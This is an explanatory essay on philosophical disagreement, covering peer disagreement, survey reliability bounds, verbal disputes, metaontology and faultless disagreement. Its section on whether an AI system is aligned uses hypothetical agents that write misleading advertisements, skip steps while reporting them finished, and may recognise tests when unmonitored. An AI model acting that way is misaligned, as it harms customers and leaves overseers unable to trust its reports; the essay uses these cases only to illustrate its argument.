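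Conciliationism is also harder to apply in philosophy than in the restaurant case. The friends can check their sums with a calculator, and past meals have shown how often each of them is right, but philosophers have no such record for the big questions. Elga himself argues that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related matters too, and so may have no neutral grounds for regarding each other as peers. Philosophers on opposite sides of a dispute about the mind might say the same, although each side has an interest in believing this about its opponents.

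Beebee gives a different reason for taking disagreement seriously. A visitor at a zoo sees what looks like a zebra. A friend remarks that it could be a cleverly painted mule, and most philosophers would say that the visitor can ignore this and still know that the animal is a zebra. Now suppose the friend sincerely believes it is a mule. She has read that the zoo is short of money, has heard from a reliable source that it disguises cheap animals as expensive ones, and remembers that the animal looked ill and somewhat different last month. The visitor thinks she is giving too little weight to how unlikely the story is, and she thinks he is naive. Beebee concludes that neither of them now knows what the animal is, even if one of them is right. She thinks philosophers in a lasting dispute are in the same position, or a worse one, because any deception by the zoo would eventually be discovered.

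Beebee illustrates the gap between individual and collective knowledge with a police investigation. A detective asks her team what they know about a suspect. She cannot use the answer if one officer is sure that he lives with his mother and another is equally sure that he lives with his sister. One of the officers may know where he lives, but the team does not. Beebee expects that if the world's philosophers met to list what they know, the list would include few substantive claims.

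Brennan defends outsider scepticism, the view that people without philosophical opinions should not study philosophy in order to acquire true ones. He distinguishes it from insider scepticism, the view that even the best philosophers lack good reasons for their opinions. His outsider wants true beliefs but is equally concerned to avoid false ones, so she will adopt a method only if it is more likely than not to lead her to the truth. Suppose ten theories of consciousness each have the support of a tenth of the profession. If she studies the subject and ends up accepting one of them, her chance of having picked the true one is about one in ten. Brennan compares her to a traveller who wants to go to São Paulo and boards a random flight out of Dallas, although the traveller, unlike the outsider, finds out on landing whether she chose correctly.

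The comparison assumes that the outsider will pick a theory at random, or in proportion to its support among philosophers. Brennan admits that this is only a stand-in for how people really form opinions. Christians who take up philosophy are probably more likely than atheists to become moral realists, and he suspects that students at Harvard are more likely than students in Canberra to become Kantians. An outsider with no such leanings might do better than the average philosopher, or might never reach a conclusion.

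### How far the surveys limit reliability

Part of the sceptical argument is simple arithmetic and does not depend on any view about peers. In the survey question about Newcomb's problem, 39.0% of respondents endorsed taking both boxes and 31.2% endorsed taking only the closed one. If one of these answers is right, then at most 39% of respondents had endorsed the right answer. More generally, let r be the share of a group that endorsed the right answer, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the shares that endorsed each of the answers on offer. If exactly one of those answers is right, then

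$$\min_i s_i \;\le\; r \;\le\; \max_i s_i$$

Whichever of the two answers is right, at most 56% of the respondents who chose exactly one of them chose correctly, which is not much better than tossing a coin. The remaining 61% cannot all be counted as mistaken, because many of them were undecided or gave another answer. These percentages exclude the 714 of the 1,785 respondents who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

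The bound applies to a group's answers to one question, and it assumes that exactly one of the answers on offer is right. If the question is ambiguous, some of the people who gave other answers may have been right. A high share for the leading answer also doesn't guarantee that many people are right. About 80% said that there is an external world and that people can know about it, but the arithmetic is consistent with either 80% or only 5% of the group being right.

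The bound also does not apply to each member of the group. A particular philosopher may have the right answer to every question in the survey. Smaller groups may also do much better or much worse than the profession as a whole. Decision theorists, for example, favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem much more heavily than other philosophers do, so they are either far more reliable on this question or considerably less. *unreliable philosophy* (2012), a blog post replying to Brennan, asks whether philosophy in general is the right group for judging how reliable a person or a method is. The question is fair, but choosing a more flattering group requires evidence that its members are more reliable, and agreement among them is not enough.

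The figures are even weaker evidence of how well people judge individual arguments, which the survey did not cover. Philosophers who disagree about whether to take one box or both may still agree, correctly, that a particular argument for taking one box has a false premise.

Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from the same kind of arithmetic. Walker (2022), in *Na-Na, Na-Na, Boo-Boo*, argues that when three or more theories compete, a philosopher who disbelieved all of them would have more accurate beliefs than the average philosopher. One of Walker's scoring rules gives 1 point for believing a truth or disbelieving a falsehood, takes away 1.1 points for the opposite mistakes, and gives nothing for suspending judgement. Suppose that exactly one of the three main theories in ethics is true. Someone who disbelieves all three is right twice and wrong once, and scores 0.9. Someone who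 believes the true theory and disbelieves the others scores 3, while someone who believes a false theory and disbelieves the other two scores −1.2. If q is the chance of having picked the true theory, believing one of them pays only when

$$3q - 1.2(1-q) > 0.9, \quad\text{that is, when } q > 0.5$$

In 2009, 38% of those who chose one of the three theories chose the most popular. Even if that theory is true, the people who chose one would score about 0.4 on average, less than half of what someone who disbelieves everything would score.

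The arithmetic is sound, but a person can score well by holding beliefs that are easy to get right. With ten rival theories, someone who disbelieved them all would be right nine times out of ten and still not know which was true. Most people who ask what makes an action wrong would not count that as success. Walker's result is better read as a warning against confidence than as advice on finding answers.

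### Replies to the sceptic

Chalmers denies that disagreement always destroys an individual's knowledge. He thinks he would still know he was conscious, and could still use that claim as a premise, even if any number of his peers denied that consciousness exists. Lewis took a similar view of his dispute with Graham Priest, who believes that some contradictions are true. Lewis was sure that none can be, and wrote that "the one who's right in a philosophers' impasse typically knows that he's right." If this is correct, a good argument can give someone knowledge of its conclusion even if her peers reject it.

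Chalmers's example is unusually favourable, since people have a kind of access to their own consciousness that they lack to the truth about free will. In most disputes both sides have read the same arguments, and each thinks the other has weighed them badly. The reply does show that the sceptic needs more than disagreement. She must also show that the people who disagree are equally well placed to know the answer, which will be easier for some questions than for others. But one philosopher's knowledge is of limited use to an onlooker, who is in the position of Beebee's detective.

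Another reply applies the sceptical argument to itself. Philosophers who study disagreement are peers if anyone is, and they disagree about conciliationism. Christensen and Elga should therefore lose confidence in it when they find that Kelly rejects it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on conciliationism, but it does not show that the view is false, because a realist has to allow that a theory may be true even if nobody can confidently believe it.

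Brennan's argument is less vulnerable to this reply. He grants, for the sake of argument, that peers can reasonably disagree, but says that the outsider wanted true beliefs and philosophy can still offer her only justified ones. He also suggests that philosophical methods may be reliable on the few matters his argument needs, such as probability and what makes two people peers. That is possible, but he needs a reason to think the methods are reliable on those matters in particular, and the dispute over conciliationism suggests that philosophers agree no more about peer disagreement than about other topics.

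Some philosophers would say that truth is not the main aim of philosophy. In a 2020 survey, 56% of respondents chose understanding as its most important aim and 42% chose truth or knowledge, with many choosing more than one. Brennan replies that if accepting a theory cured tooth decay, that would make the theory useful but wouldn't make it a good theory. Understanding is much closer to truth than that kind of benefit is, and Brennan accepts it as a substitute. But he would still want to know whether philosophers who contradict one another can all have understood the matter.

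*unreliable philosophy* also asks whether there is any better alternative to doing philosophy as well as one can. Someone who is merely curious has one, because she can remain agnostic, as Brennan recommends. People who have to act cannot always do that. Someone deciding whether to give up fish has to eat something in the meantime, and cannot wait until philosophers agree about whether fish can suffer.

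## The view that many of the disputes are about words

The arithmetic about how reliable philosophers are depends on the assumption that people who give different answers to a question are disagreeing about the same thing. If two philosophers mean different things by "free will", their dispute is verbal, so both may be right and neither has refuted the other.

The most famous example comes from William James's *What Pragmatism Means* (1907). On a camping trip, James returned from a walk to find his companions arguing about an imaginary squirrel clinging to a tree trunk. A man moves round the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves round just as fast, keeping the tree between them. The man goes round the tree, but does he go round the squirrel? The campers were evenly split, and each side wanted James's vote. He told them that it depended on what they meant by "going round". The man went round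 the squirrel in the sense that he was north of it, then east, south and west of it. But he did not go round it in the sense of passing beside and behind it, because the squirrel kept its belly towards him all the time. Most of the campers thought this settled the matter, but one or two called it "a shuffling evasion" and said they had meant plain English "round".

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in the sentence, and partly verbal when it arises only partly because of that. James concluded that a dispute is idle if it would make no practical difference which side was right, but an idle dispute need not be verbal. Chalmers gives the example of whether the number of odd digits among the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi is odd. The answer makes no practical difference, yet people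 who disagreed about it would not be disagreeing about words.

On this definition, the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. If the campers had agreed that the man went round some animal but disagreed about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, their dispute would have been factual. The definition also covers the campers who insisted on plain English. If "go round" has only one meaning in English and everyone meant to use it correctly, then one side said something false. Chalmers still counts the dispute as verbal, because the campers could settle it by finding out how English speakers use the phrase, without learning anything new about the squirrel.

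### Banning the disputed word

The obvious way to detect a verbal dispute is to ask both sides for definitions, but people often cannot define words that they use perfectly well. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, while knowing that it has lungs and warm blood. He and the naturalist Linnaeus could agree about everything in a whale's body without either having an exact definition of "fish". Chalmers therefore proposes a test that does not need definitions:

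1. Ban the disputed word and its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about. Roughly, if they came to agree that the new sentence was true, they would also agree that the original was true, and the same for false.
3. If there is such a sentence, and the disagreement about it is not itself verbal, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it was wholly verbal, apart from one kind of exception.

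Two jurors who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. Astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet will find it much harder to name anything about Pluto that they disagree on once they stop using the word "planet". They may disagree about how astronomers should use the word, but Chalmers does not count this at the second step, because it bears on the original dispute only through the word's meaning.

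The test takes some judgement, since the parties have to tell whether the new disagreement is verbal. If they are unsure, they can ban the word now causing trouble and repeat the test.

Chalmers applies the test to the dispute between compatibilists about free will and their opponents. Instead of using the term "free will", one can label each side's definition separately, with freedom₁ as the ability to do what one wants and freedom₂ as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The two sides may well agree that a person whose every action was fixed by earlier causes could have freedom₁ but not freedom₂.

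They may still disagree about whether people with only freedom₁ are morally responsible for what they do. If so, their dispute was at least partly about responsibility, and they can continue it in those terms. Or they may agree that freedom₁ is enough for a limited kind of responsibility and that only freedom₂ would justify punishing people because they deserve to suffer. Then they disagree only about which of the two to call "free will". Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson may disagree in the first way, and J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom in the second. The survey figures on free will do not show how many respondents disagree about more than the word.

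In *Free will as an open scientific problem*, Mark Balaguer says that anyone who wants to know how people make decisions can set aside the term "free will", define technical terms such as "Humean freedom" and "L-freedom", and investigate the kinds of freedom they name.

### Whether an AI system is aligned

People who argue about whether an AI system is aligned can use the same test. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to make a weak product sound effective, and the agent writes a misleading advertisement. An engineer at the company says the agent is aligned, and a consumer advocate says it is not. When they stop using the word, they find they agree that the agent did what the company intended and would do so again. They also agree that the advertisement will mislead customers and that the company should not run it. Their dispute was verbal, because the engineer was using "aligned" for systems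 that pursue their operators' aims and the advocate was using it for systems that treat everyone acceptably.

Now suppose two engineers disagree about whether the agent is aligned, and both use "aligned" to mean that it pursues its operators' aims. One expects it to follow instructions even when nobody can check its work. The other expects it to skip difficult steps and report that it has finished. They can state this disagreement without the word "aligned", and can investigate it by giving the agent tasks that appear unmonitored. The results might be inconclusive, because the agent might recognise the test, but the engineers would still be disagreeing about the agent.

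Two other people might agree about everything the agent would do but disagree about whether it really aims to serve the company or only behaves as if it does. The next word to ban is then "aim". Without that word, one of them may say that an internal representation of the company's interests controls what the agent does, and the other may deny this. In that case, researchers can look for that representation inside the model. If the two cannot name any difference in the agent's behaviour or its workings, they are probably arguing about the word "aim". The question of whether a system has a hidden goal may also need to be restated without the word "goal" before anyone treats it as a plain matter of fact.

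### Words with no substitute

The test has an exception for words that are too basic to replace. If a language's only predicate were "tall", people who banned it could no longer state a disagreement about someone's height, even if the disagreement was real. Chalmers thinks the same thing happens with a few English words. A follower of Immanuel Kant and a consequentialist may disagree about whether an act is right. Without "right", they can still disagree about whether one ought to do it, but if they also give up "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer state the disagreement. They may still disagree about whether to do it, even if they agree about its consequences and about whether it breaks a promise.

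Chalmers says the same about consciousness. If the word "conscious" is barred, someone can still say that mice have experiences, but this is the same claim in other words. Chalmers calls such disputes bedrock disputes. A dispute is bedrock with respect to a word if it is substantive and what the parties are arguing about cannot be explained by a disagreement stated without that word or its close relatives.

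When the parties can find nothing left to disagree about, either the dispute was verbal or they have reached bedrock, and the test cannot show which. Daniel Dennett holds that once people agree about what an animal can distinguish, report and so on, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty. Chalmers thinks there is a further question, and a hard one. To identify bedrock, he suggests looking for words that are often used to explain other words but are hard to explain themselves, though he admits he has no foolproof method. He thinks people can rarely claim to have reached bedrock. For example, if two people disagreed about whether a vehicle was a car but agreed about everything else to do with it, hardly anyone would think they had found a deep question about cars.

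Chalmers does not think that all of philosophy is about words, because some disputes are bedrock. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, he argues that many debates about free will and language have a significant verbal element, but he finds it quite implausible that the mind–body problem and many questions about what people ought to do are verbal in this way. The dispute about whether fish are conscious may be only partly verbal. Some philosophers who doubt that fish are conscious may take "conscious" to mean self-aware, and could agree with their opponents once they had said so. Others may think that fish feel nothing at all, and they would still disagree.

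### Disputes about what exists

Philosophers disagree most sharply about whether "exist" is a bedrock term. For example, some hold that there are no tables, only particles arranged in the shape of a table, while others hold that there are both. The two sides expect to see and touch the same things, so they may only be choosing between two ways of talking.

Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, gave the classic argument for this suspicion. He says that people introduce a linguistic framework, a system of expressions with rules for using them, to talk about a new kind of thing. Questions asked within a framework, which he calls internal questions, have answers. Within the framework for physical objects, one can look to find out whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk. Within the framework for numbers, one can prove that there is a prime number greater than a hundred,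 and it is trivial that there are numbers, since five is a number.

Philosophers who argue at length about whether numbers exist must therefore be asking whether the whole system of numbers is real. Carnap calls this an external question, and thinks it has no factual content unless somebody can explain it in scientific terms. People can sensibly ask whether to adopt the system, but this is a practical decision that depends on how simple, efficient and fruitful it is for their purposes. Physicists, for example, could describe positions using only fractions, because every measurement gives a fraction. But then a square with sides of length 1 would have a diagonal with no exact length, and geometry would become very complicated. Carnap considers this a good reason to use the real numbers, but not evidence that they are real in some deeper sense.

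Many philosophers believe that Quine refuted this distinction. Quine denied that there is a sharp line between truths that depend only on the rules of a language and truths about the world. Carnap relies on such a line when he says that the rules alone settle questions about numbers. Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, acknowledges this consensus but argues that Quine's criticisms do not undermine Carnap's main points. The objection applies less to Chalmers's test, because two people can ban a word and see what they still disagree about without assuming that any sentence is true by definition.

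Eli Hirsch has a different test, which Chalmers describes. It involves two imaginary communities, one where everybody talks like a philosopher who denies that there are tables and one where everybody talks like her opponent. The dispute is verbal if both philosophers, interpreting the two languages correctly, would agree that each speaks the truth in her own language. Hirsch says a correct interpretation should be charitable, meaning that it avoids attributing certain kinds of error to speakers. The people in the first community can see the furniture as well as anyone, so when they say "there are no tables" they probably mean something true, perhaps that no table is a basic object. On this interpretation, neither philosopher is mistaken.

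Chalmers replies that charity can go wrong with bedrock terms. Suppose one well-informed community says that only humans are conscious, and another says that flies are conscious. A charitable interpreter would conclude that they mean different things by "conscious". But they may mean the same thing, in which case one community is wrong about flies. Hirsch's test therefore gives the right result about tables only if "exist" is not a bedrock term, which his opponents dispute.

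Theodore Sider, one of those opponents, argues that disputes about what exists concern an especially fundamental meaning of "there is". His reply assumes that some vocabularies fit the world better than others. Ishmael can say many true things while calling whales fish, but a biologist who groups them with mammals can explain why they have lungs and feed their young on milk. If one meaning of "there is" similarly fits the world best, philosophers can ask whether there are tables in that sense, and one side will be wrong even if both speak truly in their own languages. The reply is more convincing about whales than about tables, because biologists can point to what their classification explains, whereas the two sides in the dispute about tables predict the same observations.

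Timothy Williamson and Jonathan Schaffer have raised a simpler objection to Chalmers, that whether the man goes round the squirrel is a question about a man and a squirrel, and such questions are worth getting right. Chalmers answers that someone who knows that the man goes round in the first sense but not in the second already knows everything important about them, and may lack only knowledge of what "go round" means. He contrasts this with a dispute about the exact position of a particle. That dispute is normally pointless too, but if the path of an asteroid heading for the Earth depended on the particle's position, nobody could find the answer by studying how people use words. Chalmers's answer works well for the squirrel case, but it does not help with bedrock terms, because there the parties have no neutral words in which to state everything important first.

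Philosophers are divided over whether disputes about existence are substantial. In the 2020 survey, about 700 people answered a question on metaontology, the study of the nature of questions about existence. Heavyweight realism, roughly the view that such questions have objective and substantial answers, had 39% support. Another 28% favoured deflationary realism, on which things do exist but this takes much less to establish than heavyweight realists suppose, and 12% favoured anti-realism, which denies that there are objective answers. The other 22% gave some other response. Philosophers were about as divided over one of the disputes themselves, the question of when several things make up a larger one, where the most popular answer had 35%. A critic who dismisses an argument about existence as merely verbal is taking a side in another philosophical dispute.

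### Arguing about how to use a word

The astronomers who could find nothing to disagree on about Pluto itself may still have disagreed about how to use the word "planet". In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) call a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation when people use a word in competing ways and thereby argue, often without realising it, about how best to use it. An astronomer who says "Pluto is not a planet" may be urging her colleagues to adopt a meaning of "planet" that excludes Pluto, while her opponent may be urging them to keep a wider one. Both statements may be true in their speakers' own senses of the word, but the two proposals still conflict.

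Plunkett and Sundell developed this idea in response to R. M. Hare, who imagined a missionary arriving on an island where people use "good" to praise those who collect many scalps, while the missionary uses it to praise the meek. Hare inferred from their disagreement that they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell reply that the missionary and the islanders could mean different things by the word and still disagree about which people deserve a word of praise. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, they stress that they don't need to prove that a given dispute works this way, because the possibility is enough to show that genuine disagreement does not by itself establish a shared meaning. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, they also suggest that some debates within philosophy are negotiations of this kind.

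How people use a word can matter a great deal. Chalmers mentions "marriage", "murder" and "torture", whose boundaries affect what the law allows and what the public will tolerate. One person might argue for using "free will" to mean freedom₁ because the term is useful in judging what people do, while another might argue for freedom₂ so as to deny that anyone has free will and weaken the case for retributive punishment. Similarly, if a law allowed companies to release only aligned systems, the company could release its agent under the engineer's definition of "aligned" but not under the consumer advocate's. The two would then be arguing about what the law should allow, and further tests of the agent would not settle that.

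Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Hare's own story supports the claim that they aren't necessary, since the missionary and the islanders would still disagree about whether to kill people for their scalps if they gave up the word "good". Two editors could also negotiate over how a dictionary should use a technical term without disagreeing about any value beyond clarity, which suggests that such negotiations aren't sufficient.

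### What such a critique can get right

A critic can be right that two people are talking past each other, but to show it she has to consider what those particular people mean, since another pair could have a factual dispute in the same words. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz 2020) says that if the diagnosis is correct, it would seem right to declare the dispute over. A mistaken diagnosis can therefore do harm. If a critic persuaded the two engineers that they were only arguing about the word "aligned", they might never find out whether the agent skips steps when nobody is checking. They can protect themselves by trying to state their disagreement without the word, and if they succeed, the critic was wrong. If they fail, she may be right, but they may also have overlooked a way to state it, or have a real disagreement that can't be put in other terms.

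A critic can also be right that an argument changes the meaning of a word midway. Suppose somebody argues:

1. The agent does what its operators intend, so it is aligned.
2. An aligned agent does not harm the public.
3. So this agent does not harm the public.

Here, aligned₁ means that a system pursues its operators' aims, and aligned₂ means that it treats everyone acceptably. The first line supports only the claim that the agent is aligned₁, but the second line is plausible only for agents that are aligned₂. The agent that wrote the misleading advertisement was aligned₁ and still harmed customers. This objection is right even if the agent in the argument is harmless, just as the objection to Kocherlakota's proof was right although his proposition was true. The author can repair the argument by using one meaning throughout, but will then need either a reason to think that aligned₁ systems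 never harm the public or better evidence that this agent is aligned₂.

Finally, a critic can be right that a definition serves its purpose badly. Chalmers recommends that philosophers spend less time asking what knowledge or meaning really is, and more time asking what they want the concept to do and what could do it. Mathematicians made progress when they defined the limit of a sequence or function, because they could use the definition to explain continuity and rates of change. On this view, Gettier's objection is partly about how people use the word "know", which matters little to anyone who isn't studying language. But Gettier also showed that a justified true belief can be right by luck, and excluding luck is one thing people want the concept of knowledge to do. Philosophers who still define knowledge as justified true belief could answer that they want the concept for something else.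 Someone who criticises a definition of "aligned" likewise has to say what the word is for. An engineer debugging an agent may need a different definition from a regulator deciding whether to allow its release.

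## The view that the answers depend on values or standpoint

A Kantian and a consequentialist can agree on all the consequences of a lie and on what their words mean, and still disagree about whether to tell it. A realist will say that one of them is wrong about what people ought to do. Other philosophers think the two may just care about different things. If so, their dispute is value-laden, meaning that at least part of it would remain even if they agreed on all the facts and meanings. On this view, an objection may be right for people with certain values and give everyone else no reason to change their minds.

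### Attitudes and errors

Expressivists, such as A. J. Ayer and Simon Blackburn, hold that people who call stealing wrong are not describing it but expressing disapproval of it. This easily explains how two people can agree on the facts and still clash. It is harder for expressivists to explain how moral arguments work. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, gives an example much like this one:

1. Stealing is wrong.
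2. If stealing is wrong, turning a blind eye to it is wrong.
3. So turning a blind eye to stealing is wrong.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines and rejects the third is being irrational. But on an account Blackburn once proposed, accepting the second line means approving of people who, if they disapprove of stealing, also disapprove of turning a blind eye. Someone who approves of such people without being one of them has failed to live up to her own values, but she hasn't made a mistake in logic. Expressivists have since made other proposals. They need one that works, because otherwise a critic could never fault a moral argument for being invalid.

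Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, think that moral statements are claims about the world and that none of them is true. For Mackie, stealing could be wrong only if it had a property that by itself gave everyone a reason not to steal, and he saw no place for such properties in the world that science describes. If he was right, it is correct to deny that torture is wrong and also correct to deny that kindness is wrong, so being correct does not distinguish good objections from bad ones. An error theorist can answer that some moral claims are more acceptable than others by a different standard, such as usefulness. Wright then asks why meeting that standard should not count as being true.

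### Disagreement in which nobody is wrong

Relativists try to maintain that moral and aesthetic claims can be true but that not every dispute about them involves a mistake. Suppose Olivia believes that Matisse was a better artist than Picasso and Felicity believes he was not, though both know the paintings well and have thought carefully about them. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its negation and neither has made a mistake. He thinks most people would accept that Olivia and Felicity might disagree in this way. He does not think every dispute about taste is faultless, since someone who has forgotten what one of two film stars looked like may misjudge which was prettier.

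There is a short argument that faultless disagreement is impossible:

1. If Matisse was better, what Felicity believes is not true.
2. If Matisse was not better, what Olivia believes is not true.
3. It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.
4. So either Olivia or Felicity has made a mistake.

The argument does not depend on anything about painting, so if it works, no disagreement about any subject is faultless.

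Contextualists avoid the conclusion by denying that the two disagree. They say Olivia means only that Matisse is better by her standards, and Felicity means only that he is not better by hers. MacFarlane objects in *Relativism and Disagreement* (2006) that they would then disagree no more than two people who say "My name is John" and "My name is not John". Contextualists might reply that people in a conversation are discussing a standard they share, but this would not explain disagreement outside a conversation. At the age of ten, MacFarlane used to say that fish sticks were delicious. He now says that they are not, and he seems to disagree with his younger self.

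Wright (2006), in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, points to another difficulty for contextualists. If someone says that rhubarb is delicious, it makes sense to ask why nobody else likes it. That question would be strange if the speaker had only reported his own taste. When asked this, people often retreat to saying that *they* like it, which suggests that they first claimed something more.

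Relativists say that Olivia and Felicity disagree about a single claim whose truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. By Olivia's standards her own belief is true and Felicity's is false, and by Felicity's standards it is the other way round. In later comments on Baghramian and Coliva's *Relativism*, MacFarlane explains why this is more than a difference in taste. Two people who disagree about whether licorice is tasty can both accept that if one of them is right, the other is not. Kölbel's relativism leads him to reject the third line of the argument. He thinks it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from one's own perspective, and neither woman has done that.

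Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, replies that this does not allow the two women to regard each other as faultless. When Olivia assesses Felicity's belief by her own standards, she has to call it false, and so mistaken. If she assesses it by Felicity's standards, she can call it true, but then it is no longer clear that they disagree. Similarly, someone in New York who says the weather is hot does not disagree with someone in Scotland who says it is cool.

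Wright's earlier solution was to give up a rule of classical logic. The argument would then show that Olivia and Felicity cannot both be right, but not that one of them in particular is wrong. He now thinks this would satisfy only an onlooker, because Olivia would still have to regard Felicity as mistaken. He therefore proposes that "true" and "false" imply less in matters of taste than elsewhere. When Olivia calls Felicity's belief false, she records her disagreement without implying that Felicity has misperceived or misjudged anything. This allows for both disagreement and tolerance. But if calling a view false only records disagreement, a critic of that view can be right only in some other way.

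According to a review of *Truth Without Objectivity*, Kölbel extends his account of faultless disagreement, in which nobody is wrong, from licorice to the claim that cheating on one's spouse is bad. Many people who would say that nobody is wrong about licorice would not say the same about cheating, so they need some way to tell which subjects allow faultless disagreement.

### Wright's test

Wright proposed a test for this in his book *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). A subject has what he calls cognitive command if one can know in advance that any disagreement about it involves a fault in someone's thinking or information. He makes an exception for disagreements due to vagueness, because two people may disagree about whether a man with thinning hair is bald without either being at fault.

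Wright explains the idea by comparing beliefs to photographs. If two photographs of the same scene conflict, one of the cameras was faulty or somebody misused it. If people's beliefs about a subject likewise depict an independent reality and those beliefs conflict, at least one person's thinking or information must be faulty.

Arithmetic passes the test. In Christensen's restaurant example, one friend calculates $43 and the other $45 for the same share of the bill, so they know before checking the sum that at least one of them has made a mistake.

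Comedy seems to fail this test. Two people may hear the same joke, understand every word and be equally sober, yet only one may laugh. That alone wouldn't show that either had missed something.

A critic can still be right that something is not funny. Wright recalls how the British comic magician Tommy Cooper had a fatal heart attack during a trick and slid down the stage curtain. Most of the audience laughed until they realised that he was ill. They had been amused, but they would no longer have said that it was funny. A claim that something is funny or fun can also fail because the speaker had inhaled laughing gas, his reactions vary for no clear reason, or hardly anyone else reacts as he does. People accept these things as reasons to withdraw such a claim, and Wright does not think a critic who points them out has to be uncovering a hidden fact about funniness.

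Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, is a harder case. The best-known problem in the field comes from Derek Parfit. One version compares three worlds, with welfare measured so that any life above zero is worth living:

| World | People | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million, and 1 million more | 100 for the first million, 50 for the others |
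| B | 2 million | 80 |

A+ does not seem worse than A, since it only adds people whose lives are worth living and harms nobody. B seems better than A+, because it is more equal and has a higher average. So B does not seem worse than A. Repeating these steps doubles the population each time and multiplies everyone's welfare by 0.8, so that after n rounds the population and the welfare of each person are

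$$N_n = 2^n \text{ million}, \qquad w_n = 100 \times 0.8^n$$

After twenty rounds there are about a trillion people, each with a welfare of just over 1. If every step was sound, this world is no worse than A. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

One philosopher accepts the conclusion. Another says that adding people with less good lives can make a world worse, and a third denies that "no worse than" carries over from one comparison to the next. None of them lacks information, because the example stipulates all the relevant facts, whereas people who disagree about whether fish are conscious all lack information that would help. The three philosophers may also reason equally well, since each can have a consistent set of beliefs.

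A realist can answer that at least one of the three has a false moral belief, and that this is itself a fault. But if a false belief were enough, comedy would pass the test too, by the argument about Olivia and Felicity. The realist has to identify some further fault, such as a bias or an unreliable intuition, and show that there must be one whenever people disagree about populations. Nobody has shown this, so there is no good reason to think that population ethics has cognitive command. Wright suspects the same of disputes about the moral status of animals, individual freedom and mercy killing.

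Even a clear failure would not prove that such questions have no answers. In the 3:16 interview *Truth, Objectivity, Meaning and Realism*, Wright says that a realist about a subject can allow that people's best methods for studying it are inadequate. If they are, careful thinkers might disagree about a matter of fact. But someone who explains the disputes about populations this way gives up the main reason for comparing moral thinkers to cameras.

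### Rescher on cognitive values

Nicholas Rescher extended the idea beyond ethics. In *The Strife of Systems* (1985), he argued that philosophical problems typically arise when several claims are each plausible but cannot all be true. Stoljar's boundary problems have the same form. Rescher held that logic and evidence do not determine which claims to give up, and that the choice also depends on cognitive values, such as the weight one gives to simplicity, generality or agreement with common sense.

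A philosopher who cares most about simplicity in a theory may accept the repugnant conclusion, while one who cares more about fitting her judgements of particular cases will reject a step in the argument for it. Someone reluctant to believe in anything physics does not need will give up presentism sooner than someone who puts more trust in ordinary experience of time. Rescher still thought that one position is the most reasonable for a person with a given set of cognitive values, and that a critic can show she has not reached it.

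Most philosophers accept part of this. In the 2020 survey, 70% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% took the opposite view. But Rescher's explanation is hard to test, because one would need to find out what a philosopher values without relying on the position being explained. For example, one could not infer that she values simplicity just because she accepts a strange conclusion. Philosophers also argue about how much simplicity should count, and a realist can say that some of them give it the wrong weight. Rescher's theory is itself a philosophical position, so if it is correct, people whose cognitive values differ from his may reasonably reject it.

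### Reflective equilibrium and human-like philosophy

Philosophers who weigh principles against particular judgements usually aim for reflective equilibrium. Someone starts with a principle, such as "maximise total welfare", and compares it with her judgements about cases. If they conflict, she changes whichever she is less willing to keep, and continues until her principles and judgements fit together. She may give up an intuition in the process, as when someone who thought it was fine to eat meat comes to think it is wrong.

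In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues that AI systems will have to do philosophy. People learn words like "honest" and "manipulative" from familiar cases and use philosophy to decide how they apply to unfamiliar ones. Advanced AI systems will meet cases that no human has faced. For example, a system that could predict exactly how people would react to anything it told them would have to decide which ways of influencing them were manipulative. It could not always ask them, because it might foresee that they would answer yes to one wording of the question and no to another.

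Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend such concepts. People deciding whether they may use pigs in medical experiments can reach different answers because they hold different values, or because they refine the same values differently. They may still care about refining their values in their own way, even if they can't say exactly what that way is. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He leaves open whether it is also correct in some absolute sense. Teaching it may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching mathematics.

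He does not think all reasoning without experiments is like this. Different alien species would plausibly assess the safety of a new technology in similar ways, because there is a fact about whether it will cause a disaster, but they might never converge on ethics. He also expects that very advanced systems will be able to do human-like philosophy, and that it will be harder to make them do it when they could reason in some other way.

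Humans may not all reflect in the same way either. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and compares the question of whose philosophy an AI system should do to the question of whom it should be aligned to. Even one person may have no single reflective equilibrium. If the order in which she considers cases can affect what she concludes, there may be no fact about what she would conclude "on reflection" until we specify how she reflects.

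### What a critic can get right

Even if the answer to a question depends on values, a critic can still be right that someone's commitments are inconsistent. Anyone who accepts every step from A to the world of a trillion people, but also says that this world is worse than A, contradicts herself. The critic can point this out without a theory of population ethics. But the contradiction does not show which belief to give up, so two people who accept the criticism may revise their views in opposite ways.

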